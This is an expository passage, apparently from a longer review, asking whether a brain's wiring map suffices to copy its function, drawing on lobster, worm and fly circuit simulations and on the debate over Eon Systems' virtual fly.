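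The synapse connects the same two cells under all three rules, but its weight changes differently over time. The Hebbian and error-correcting rules give the same change here, but if the same input arrives again, the Hebbian rule adds 0.055 and the error-correcting rule adds 0.045. After many repetitions, the Hebbian weight grows without limit, while the error-correcting weight settles at 1. Under the reward-gated rule, each punishment shrinks the weight by 10%, until almost nothing is left.

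Some of these rules also need a reward or a target supplied from elsewhere. In a brain, other cells presumably calculate these signals and deliver them to the synapse, so a complete map would include those cells' connections, but a bare graph doesn't show which connections carry the reward. Someone who copies the graph and adds their own reward has chosen the network's objective as well as its learning rule.

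### Twenty million versions of a lobster's stomach circuit

The two-unit loop is artificial, but real circuits seem to have comparable freedom. The best evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of about thirty neurons that Byrnes contrasted with a single line of code. It moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about once every second and a half.

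Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified version of the lobster circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to largely determine the voltage of the receiving cell. They chose each neuron from five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels. Trying every combination produced 20,250,000 circuits. They compared the rhythms these circuits produced with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of the cycle and of each burst.

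About four million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order, and 452,516, or 2.2%, also matched the lobsters on all 15 features. The successful circuits could be very different from each other. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm with suitable synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. The seventh, between two of the follower neurons, had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

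Conversely, when Prinz and colleagues kept all the synaptic strengths the same and changed only the neurons, they got very different rhythms. In some, one or more cells stayed silent or fired steadily without bursts, and in others the cells fired in the wrong order.

If many combinations work, a copy of a brain doesn't have to match every number. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed, in a circuit with just three neurons. The exact percentage depends on which strengths the researchers tried, but the result suggests that anyone copying a brain would need some way to find a combination that works.

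The simulations also bear on whether a particular topology is necessary. Setting a synapse's strength to zero is equivalent to removing it, and for at least six of the seven synapses, some successful circuit had that synapse set to zero.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, challenged the conclusion that animals build their circuits with such different parameters, and questioned whether a database of models can answer that sort of question. The objection is reasonable, because a simulation shows which parameters could work, not which ones lobsters have. But at least some of the variation is real. Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements of the same identifiable neuron in different animals, in which the density of particular ion channels varied severalfold.

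Later simulations of the same circuit also found that different parameters can produce similar rhythms. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a 2026 modelling paper, simplified pyloric circuits had nearly the same timing even though seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) found that the rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' ion channels. For this circuit, then, someone who recorded the strength of every synapse but guessed the properties of the cells would have measured the parameters to which the rhythm is less sensitive.

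Circuits that look identical can also respond differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of oscillating cells, which shifts the timing of their activity and reveals how strongly they connect. A copy that matches the original in ordinary conditions might therefore behave quite differently in a new situation, which is a serious worry if the goal is general intelligence.

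### One circuit in several chemical states

In a living animal, neuromodulators keep changing a circuit's parameters. The stomatogastric ganglion also produces a slower rhythm that drives the animal's grinding teeth, and many of its neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other. Neuromodulators can silence a synapse that is visible under a microscope, or make a steadily firing cell fire in bursts.

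Eve Marder, who has studied this ganglion for decades, argues in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the connectome provides only "a minimal structure", from which neuromodulators build the working circuits. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, similarly concluded in *Beyond the connectome* that each map contains several circuits, only some of which are active at any moment.

The worm *C. elegans* has a sensory neuron, ADL, that can respond to a chemical released by other worms. ADL's ordinary synapses make the worm avoid the chemical, while its gap junctions, which pass electric current directly between cells, encourage the worm to join the others. Which effect is stronger depends on the worm's chemical state. Someone with a perfect map of ADL's connections could explain either behaviour after seeing it, but could not predict from the map which one would occur. Similarly,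 in the eyes of vertebrates, cells release dopamine around dawn, which switches the retina's circuits from night vision to day vision.

Knowing which chemical is present isn't always enough either. Gutierrez and Marder (2014) found that modulating a single neuron in a circuit could change the whole pattern of activity or do almost nothing, depending on the strengths of the synapses, even when the architecture was the same. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) examines how to make a circuit switch rhythms while its connections stay fixed. Model neurons that behave alike in isolation can have very different internal settings, so they respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. The paper concludes that altering the connections is an unreliable way to change the rhythm, and its method adjusts the properties of the cells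 instead.

All of these circuits are much simpler than a cortex, and most of the examples involve rhythms or reflexes. A large network trained on lots of data might learn to do without neuromodulators, much as language models have. But that would be an argument for replacing the brain's methods, and it would leave open whether the cortical topology had contributed anything.

### Different rules in one neuron

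A builder who wants to use the brain's own learning rule has a problem, because the brain seems to have more than one. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) observed individual synapses on pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex while mice learned a movement. These neurons have apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, and basal dendrites, which spread out around the cell body.

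The two sets of dendrites followed different rules. A synapse on an apical dendrite tended to get stronger if it was active at the same time as its neighbours. A synapse on a basal dendrite tended to get stronger if it was active at the same time as the neuron itself spiked, which is much closer to Hebb's idea. When Wright and colleagues blocked the neurons from spiking, basal synapses strengthened less and apical synapses were unaffected, which is good evidence that the difference is causal.

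Wright told PsyPost (*Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*) that using several learning rules together may let a neuron perform separate computations in parallel, but the experiment didn't test that. *Modeling somatic and dendritic spike mediated plasticity at the single neuron and network level* (Bono and Clopath, 2017) provides some support for the idea. In its simulations, several kinds of plasticity operated at once in each model neuron, and networks of neurons with dendrites kept memories for longer while learning new associations.

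The hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, has further rules for changing synapses. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes one in which a single large electrical event in a dendrite strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after it, even if the two cells a synapse connects do not fire together. *Long-term potentiation*, a review of fifty years of research on the strengthening of synapses, reports evidence that one pathway in the hippocampus supports learning without reward, while another may support learning from reward.

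"The learning rule" in the formula for a simple network may therefore be a long list of rules, with some way of assigning each synapse to one of them. Gradient descent could still be a good substitute for the whole list. It works extremely well in artificial networks, and nobody has shown that intelligence needs separate rules for apical and basal dendrites. But a wiring diagram that shows only which cell connects to which would omit each synapse's position on the neuron, the one piece of anatomy that Wright and colleagues found to matter.

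### How much a few recordings can settle

Even a map that included all the weights would leave the properties of the cells undetermined. In the two-unit loop, let each unit have a gain, g, that multiplies its input. The rates become −1 ± √(g₁g₂ab). If both weights are 2, the activity grows when both gains are 1, as before, but dies away when both are 0.25.

Combined with the wiring map, a recording from one unit, say unit 1, nearly determines the activity of the other. The rate at which unit 1's activity rises or falls gives the product of the gains. Since unit 1 receives input only from unit 2, the first equation shows how unit 2's activity changed over time, apart from its overall size.

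In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed this idea for much larger networks. They used one simulated network, the teacher, to represent a brain, and trained another, the student, to imitate it. The student had the teacher's connections but had to learn each unit's gain and bias (a constant added to the unit's input) by matching the activity of a small sample of the teacher's units. They then tested whether the student could predict the activity of the rest.

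Student networks that had the connectome and matched the sample predicted the other units well above chance. Students without the connectome could match the sample but failed to predict the other units. Surprisingly, the number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality here means how many independent numbers are needed to describe what all the units are doing together. For example, a network that keeps track of which way a fly is facing may have many neurons, but much of their activity reflects a single angle. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested their method on networks based on that system and on the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae. Their theory also identifies which neurons would be the most informative to record next.

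This is probably the best theoretical news for people who want to copy brains, because it means that a connectome is useful even when much other information is missing. But the method depends on recording from a living brain that has already learned, and researchers make connectomes from dead tissue. It's also unclear how many dimensions a human cortex uses when someone is working on a scientific problem. If the number is very large, a few recordings won't be enough. And predicting activity is easier than predicting learning, since a student can reproduce the teacher's current activity without having the rule that determines how the teacher will change.

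Knowing a circuit's task can sometimes replace the recordings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combined the fly's wiring with the task of detecting motion to predict how its neurons respond. Biologists already had a good idea what that circuit is for, but nobody can specify the task of the whole human cortex nearly as well.

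Real maps are also less complete than the one the students received. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, explains that modellers have to predict which neurotransmitter a connection uses to infer whether it excites or inhibits, and mistakes in that prediction carry over into the simulation. They estimate a connection's strength by counting its synapses, although strength probably doesn't rise in proportion to the count. *Connectomes* calls the result "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain. The problem is worse in mammals. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) says that even the best connectivity data leave realistic models of spiking networks underconstrained.

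### Reading the rules from the anatomy

Supporters of brain mapping can reasonably object to much of this, because a brain has no instructions stored outside itself. Whatever makes one synapse stronger and another weaker must consist of cells and molecules, so a detailed enough map should contain evidence of the rules that set synapse strengths as well as the strengths themselves. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both work on connectomes, call the map "the foundational blueprint of brain function".

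The reply is correct in principle, but it changes what the builder is copying. A map that records receptors, cell types and the position of each synapse includes much more than topology. A builder who works out the learning rules from such a map and adds them to the copy has accepted that topology alone isn't enough.

Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 challenge to cortical uniformity with Marcus and Dean, has since discussed how the genome could encode rewards for abstract things. According to the summary of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, what makes brains special is the set of rewards that guide their learning, rather than how they are laid out. If so, the most valuable anatomy might be the pathways that calculate and deliver rewards, many of which lie outside the cortex.

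A wiring map could give evidence about the learning rule that shaped it. Under a plain Hebbian rule, if cells A and B are often active together, the synapses from A to B and from B to A should both get stronger. Under a timing-dependent rule, a synapse gets stronger only if its input arrives just before the receiving cell fires, so if A repeatedly fires just before B, the synapse from A to B should strengthen and the one from B to A should weaken. A map with many strong two-way connections would therefore favour the plain rule, while long one-way chains would favour the timing-dependent rule.

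Seung (2009), in *Reading the Book of Memory*, proposed testing theories in roughly this way. Many models assume that whether two neurons connect depends on their types or on what they respond to, and Seung argued that new methods would finally let researchers check this. One option was to measure the responses of pairs of neurons and see which pairs connect. This is a promising way to reject bad theories when data from living animals are combined with data from microscopes.

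Identifying the right rule is harder, because different rules can produce the same weight. With the input of 1 from the earlier example, Oja's rule and the error-correcting rule with a target of 1 both end up with a weight of exactly 1, so nobody could tell from the synapse at that point which rule had produced it. A map of an adult brain mostly records such end points. Comparing animals that had learned something with animals that hadn't would give better evidence, but it would require several maps, since researchers have to slice up a brain to map it. Some connections might also have come from a genetic programme rather than from learning.

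It is hard even to tell from a wiring diagram which connections matter. In *C. elegans*, the neurons that sense a touch on the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. When researchers killed cells with a laser to see which ones the worm needed to escape the touch, only one of the 11 classes was essential, and it accounted for just four of the 31 synapses.

Several groups are trying to combine the two kinds of evidence. The goal of the Memory Decoding Challenge is to decode "a non-trivial memory" from a static map of synapses (Carboncopies Foundation, *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments*, 2025). The challenge's journal club has discussed the experiment by Wright and colleagues, which is relevant because knowing how each kind of synapse changes improves the chance of working out what made it change. In The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories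 solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, a panel of researchers who make or use connectomes debated the question. At an earlier event, a speaker on the podcast Brain Inspired described the community as "very divided".

Decoding one memory would be impressive evidence that wiring maps contain usable information about the past. Researchers would still be some way from recovering the learning rule, just as someone can read a sentence in a notebook without finding out how its owner learned to write.

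### Copying without understanding

Byrnes thinks people could build an intelligent machine by copying the cortex's algorithms, but doubts that anyone could copy a brain by measuring and simulating all its parts without knowing what they are for. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* gives the reasons for this doubt.

Milk release in mammals is one example. When young are suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus all fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. Researchers knew what they were trying to explain and had unusually easy access to the cells, but they needed decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses. The neurons coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks describe as the receiving end of the cell. These chemicals spread through the surrounding fluid without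 crossing a synapse, so a wiring diagram would not show the signals.

Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill, even though the illness may come hours after the meal. In part of the cortex, a new taste starts two chemical processes, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Experimenters who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would be baffled by their data. Byrnes also points to receptors that can set off long chains of reactions inside a cell, which affect its genes or the learning at its synapses.

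An artificial scientist probably wouldn't need to release milk or develop an aversion to oysters. Byrnes admits that the taste example might not seem important, but suspects that something similar makes it easier to recall an idea from three hours ago, which would matter for research. Byrnes could not find the paper that might have supported this guess. Byrnes accepts the conventional view that human learning mainly involves changes at synapses, but argues that other kinds of storage are too important to ignore.

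When a simulation fails, designers who know what a circuit is meant to do can check whether a missing ingredient matters and perhaps find a simpler replacement. Without that knowledge, they won't know which of the simulation's many omissions is responsible.

Byrnes contrasts this with the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *The Age of Em* that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the variables that carry the signals should be largely insulated from the rest of the cell. Artificial ears already work on this principle. If Hanson is right, engineers could measure how each type of cell turns inputs into outputs and ignore most of its chemistry. The oxytocin neurons are a difficult case for this view, because their important signals travelled by a route that researchers hadn't expected. But they are in the hypothalamus, and Byrnes thinks the cortex is much more uniform,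 so it might contain fewer such surprises.

Byrnes nonetheless wants researchers to map a human connectome, and considers this the slow and expensive step that both approaches need. Byrnes would prefer that people understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to write them as readable code, with the scan supplying the enormous tables of numbers that one person had acquired through experience. The map would therefore be most useful to someone who already had the learning rules.

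A commenter on the essay proposed skipping most of the biology. Researchers would record a real mouse with cameras and sensors, and train an artificial network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans. The first step might well work, since training a network to imitate another system's outputs is an ordinary technique. But most of the first network's abilities would come from the recordings of behaviour, not from a copy of the wiring.

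## Simulations of complete worm and fly wiring

Several groups have built simulations from the nearly complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, mostly using simple equations to fill in what the maps leave out.

### Forty years with the worm's map

Biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the nearly complete map had a major gap among the ventral cord neurons, and people who tried to fill it assumed without good reason that a few well-mapped neurons were typical of the rest. Still, the worm is about as favourable a case as anyone could hope for, because it has few neurons, biologists can identify each one by name, and the connections are much the same from one worm to the next.

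OpenWorm is an open-source project that aims to build a complete virtual worm. Its status report and roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) describes a working simulation with 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. When the simulation runs, waves of bending travel along the body. The project reports that speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of real worms.

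In OpenWorm's simulation, all 302 neurons are identical, with four kinds of ion channel based on measurements of muscle. The neurons send signals to the body but receive none back, so the simulated worm can't sense anything. The standard run lasts 15 milliseconds, whereas a real worm takes a second or more to complete one wave of crawling. When OpenWorm wrote the report, the software for automatically comparing the simulated movement with that of real worms was broken.

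OpenWorm currently simulates only crawling, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, whereas real worms also find food, avoid toxins and lay eggs. The roadmap's next steps are to give the neurons 128 distinct types, add a sense of touch, and add 31,479 interactions between neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) and their receptors. Nearly all of these steps add something other than topology. Little can be concluded from the slow progress, because OpenWorm depends on volunteers and says it has too few.

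Other groups have gone further with parts of the problem. Lei Ma's team published BAAIWorm, a model that combines the worm's brain, body and environment, in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that control movement. Left alone, the simulated neurons settle into a steady state that favours crawling forwards.

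### Signals that leave the wires

A more direct test is whether signals in a living worm go where the wiring map implies they should. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons became active under a pulse of light and glowed more brightly as calcium rose inside them, a sign of activity. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or two thirds of all the pairs in the head.

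In 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. A response was more likely if the map showed a direct connection, and less likely the longer the shortest route through the wiring. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no response, even by a strict statistical test for its absence.

A signal can take many routes between two neurons, so counting only the synapses that directly connect them isn't a fair way to predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from the anatomy, used gene activity to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. The simulation predicted the real responses less accurately than guessing the average response every time would have.

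They then used a computer to find the best strengths and signs for the worm's existing connections, without adding new ones. This comes close to testing the generous version of the sufficiency claim. Agreement improved but was still poor.

One reason is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift to their targets without crossing a synapse, as the oxytocin neurons of mammals do. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, though still not well. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would stay quiet, but in the mutants those responses shrank or vanished. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these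 chemicals, often as quickly as neurons that use synapses.

The wiring map may not be to blame for all of the disagreement. The simulation's assumptions about timing and cell properties could be wrong. The worms were also immobile during the recordings, and the genetic engineering made them sluggish even when free to move. Randi and colleagues also point out that signaling by drifting chemicals may work much better in a tiny worm than in a large brain, where the chemicals might arrive too slowly or too weakly to matter. The result is therefore stronger evidence against copying a worm from its wiring than against copying a cortex.

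### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly's brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's, so one might expect a simple simulation of it to do even worse. In fact it did surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built theirs as follows:

1. Take all 127,400 neurons that people had checked in the map of an adult fly's brain.
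2. Give every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and drifts back there after any disturbance. If it reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes and resets.
3. Make the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses.
4. Give each neuron a sign, using software that infers its neurotransmitter from the microscope images. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets, and all others excite them.
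5. Choose one number for the whole brain, the effect of a single synapse.
6. Make some sensory neurons fire, and see which other neurons fire in response.

This is an example of a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model. With voltages in millivolts and time in milliseconds, each neuron obeys two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it is currently receiving. Each spike from an excitatory neuron adds 0.275 to g for every synapse it arrives through, and each spike from an inhibitory neuron subtracts the same amount.

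Suppose a spike arrives through 100 excitatory synapses. The input jumps to 27.5, but it fades faster than the voltage can respond, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, less than the 7 mV needed to get from rest to the threshold. Two such spikes arriving together would raise the voltage by about 8.7 mV, and the neuron would fire. If an inhibitory spike arrived through another 100 synapses at the same moment, it would cancel one of them and the neuron would not fire.

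Most of the tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues set the strength of the model's synapses so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. MN9's response to sugar was therefore partly built in, but the following predictions weren't. The researchers tested them with optogenetics, which means engineering particular neurons so that light can switch them on or off.

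| Prediction from the simulation | Result in real flies |
|---|---|
| Activating any of 11 cell types, out of 106 tested, would extend the proboscis | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Silencing any of six neurons would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water | Five of the six had this effect |
| Taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress the response to weak sugar but not fully suppress it to strong sugar | Both parts were correct |
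| Of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, only one would strongly activate a neuron for grooming, though both connect to it directly | Correct |

The Ir94e result is especially good evidence because earlier research had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The grooming result is also impressive, since a prediction based only on the direct connections would have been wrong. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress the grooming neuron, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in flies.

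Altogether, 91% of the simulation's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. That figure is a little inflated by the activation experiment, in which only 14 of the 106 cell types made the fly extend its proboscis. Predicting "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time, compared with about 95% for the simulation. Without that experiment, the simulation's overall accuracy was 84%.

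Shiu and colleagues also tested whether the particular connection strengths mattered by shuffling them at random while keeping the same overall mix. Sugar activated MN9 in all the simulations with the real strengths but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths. If the shuffle moved strengths only among existing connections, as the description suggests, nearly all the shuffled brains lost the reflex even though they kept the fly's topology.

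Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something excites it, so inhibition has no effect when the simulated brain is at rest. This probably explains why the simulation was wrong about a cell type called Phantom. Phantom seems to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which would free the feeding circuit from inhibition, but in the simulation that second neuron was already silent. Cortical neurons fire even at rest, so the same simplification would be much more damaging in a copy of the cortex.

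Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the simulation. Disabling a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so Usnea may work partly through neuropeptide signalling, which also caused problems in the worm.

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits also matters a great deal. Glutamate can do either in flies, but Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation. By contrast, changing the effect of each synapse by 30% in either direction reduced accuracy only to between 85% and 88%.

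The fly simulation probably did so much better than the worm one partly because it faced an easier test. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about strong pathways from the senses to the muscles, and they warn that the simulated firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head. If someone did the same for the whole fly brain, the wiring might look much less predictive.

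### Adding a task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties, while Lappalainen and colleagues let the properties vary and used training to find them. Lappalainen's simulation covers the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share properties, so training had to find only 734 numbers: each type's resting voltage and speed of response, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types.

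To find them, the researchers showed the network video clips and trained it to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A second, smaller network translated the simulated neurons' activity into these estimates. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly's circuit had to detect the motion. Gradient descent then adjusted the 734 numbers, along with the smaller network's weights, to reduce the errors.

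The researchers used no recordings of neurons to build the simulation, so they could use recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Together, the ten versions predicted this preference correctly for all 32 cell types in which biologists already knew it. They also correctly identified two families of cells, T4 and T5, as detectors of motion in particular directions.

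Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring but random settings, the network was good at predicting whether cells prefer light or dark, but poor at predicting which direction of motion they prefer. With training but only a rough map of which cell types connect, its predictions were generally poor. A map of which individual cells connect was enough to predict that a cell would prefer some direction, but predicting the right direction also required synapse counts.

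Even with the full map and the same training, the simulated networks didn't always work the same way. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. In the 50 trained versions, it sometimes preferred upward motion, sometimes downward motion, and sometimes neither. The networks in which it preferred upward motion had the lowest average error on the task, but only 0.4% lower than those in which it preferred downward motion. A builder who checked only task performance could easily have ended up with a network in which T4c preferred the wrong direction.

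Lappalainen and colleagues expect their method to work best where each neuron connects to few others, because the wiring map then rules out more of the possible solutions. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When the method had only the list of connections, its predictions of neural activity correlated with the true activity at 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed, but at only 0.38 if 80% did. When it also had estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. This is encouraging for people who want to copy the cortex, where connections are much sparser still, though a small network that reads digits differs greatly from a cortex.

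### The embodied fly

In March 2026, a video from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating, beside a flickering image of a fly's brain. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts got millions of views, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

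Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and describes the work as an integration of existing parts. The brain is the simulation by Shiu and colleagues (Philip Shiu now works at Eon), and the visual system is the model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly, which runs in a physics simulator.

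The parts work together in a loop. An event in the virtual world, such as dust settling on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain simulation runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "walk faster" or "turn left". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the loop begins again.

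The wiring inside the brain and the choice of many of the sensory and descending neurons come from data. For example, the simulation steers using two neurons that earlier experiments had linked to turning, and MN9 controls feeding. But Eon's team chose by hand how strongly a given amount of neural activity should affect the body, and describes these choices as "somewhat arbitrary" or approximate. The simulation also uses only a handful of descending neurons, while a real fly has more than a thousand.

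The brain simulation doesn't work out how to move the legs either. Other software does that, using controllers that researchers had trained separately to imitate the movements of real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, does much of this work, but Eon has yet to add one. Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That's a reasonable way to study how the brain steers, but a viewer of the video would naturally have assumed that the simulated brain was working out the leg movements too.

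The visual activity in the video had little effect on what the fly did, and Eon calls it "decorative". The simulation largely lacks hormones, internal states such as hunger, and learning and other changes to connections. Eon says the results do not yet prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and it expects a wider range of behaviour to need additional learning and more data from living flies.

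### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington released a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, showing that a simulated fly's ability to walk proves little. They connected a simulation of the worm's brain to a simulated fly body.

The body had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles were changing. The researchers fed random mixtures of these readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else. The signals then spread through the worm's connectome. The researchers set the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from neurotransmitters, and did not train any of these connections.

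An artificial neural network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The decoder earned reward for matching the leg movements of real flies.

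The result walked like a fly, with highly realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". They argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning happened in the decoder. Engineers already use this technique, which is called reservoir computing. A fixed network, often a random one, turns its inputs into complicated patterns of activity, and a trained decoder extracts the useful parts.

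But Brunton and colleagues didn't try a random network. The journal eLife, which published the preprint with its reviews in August, called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but wanted more extensive analyses, a better description of the methods, and more discussion of the deeper problems in modelling brains. One reviewer asked for simulations with a random network or a shuffled connectome.

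Another reviewer wasn't sure the sphinx was meaningless. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the decoder might have found and used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in their simulated neurons to signals from the stepping legs, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The same reviewer suspected that the worm's brain would do worse at tasks such as navigating by sight. The sphinx shows that the wrong brain can be good enough for walking, but it's only a plausible guess that nearly any brain would be.

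Shiu, responding for Eon in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, largely accepted the criticism. Shiu said it was fair to say "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead. Shiu added that part of the company's aim had been to show that the subject was exciting and no longer science fiction.

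The Transmitter also reports that Eon joined the parts with deep reinforcement learning, which doesn't quite match Eon's own account of controllers trained by imitation and connections chosen by hand. If Eon's account is right, the two models work differently. The sphinx uses a decoder trained on the output of an unsuitable brain, while Eon's brain simulation selects among skills the body already has, through neurons that play roughly the same role in real flies. That makes Eon's fly more biologically plausible than the sphinx, but the realistic walking isn't evidence that the brain is right in either model.

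More demonstrations followed after researchers released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined viral videos of virtual flies that played computer games and controlled a robot. Most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, had trained on a single track, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw.

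### When a simulation is an emulation

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, thinks an emulation should recreate a brain's internal workings, much as a good emulator of the Commodore 64, an old home computer, recreates the machine's workings closely enough to run its original software. The sphinx isn't an emulation, as Brunton and colleagues say, because a neuron that detects smells in a worm instead receives a mix of leg angles in the sphinx.

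Carboncopies considers performance the wrong test because a body that can already balance, walk and groom can turn almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, into something that looks like behaviour. Performance is even less informative in a simple environment, where there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies would instead check whether the simulated neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, whether the simulation has the same internal compass and changes between states in the same way, and whether it contains the memories of a particular fly.

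A reviewer of the sphinx paper asked how Brunton and colleagues could have told from the results whether the model was meaningful if they had used a fly's brain and connected it properly. The best answer so far is probably Shiu and colleagues' method of switching individual neurons on and off in both the simulation and real flies, then comparing the results. A wrong brain with a clever decoder would be very unlikely to pass many such tests. The simulated feeding and grooming circuits passed most of theirs, but nobody has tested the rest of the simulated brain nearly as thoroughly.

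Someone who only wants an intelligent machine doesn't need an emulation, but the sphinx gives them reason for caution too, because its skill didn't come from its animal wiring.

### Innate reflexes and learned behaviour

Shiu and colleagues used a map of one fly's wiring and tested its predictions on other flies. This worked because a hungry fly extends its proboscis towards sugar without having to learn to. Healthy flies share this reflex, so they presumably share the wiring behind it, and one fly's map can stand in for another's. The success is therefore good evidence that wiring, together with synapse counts and signs, contains much of what a fly needs for at least two innate reflexes.

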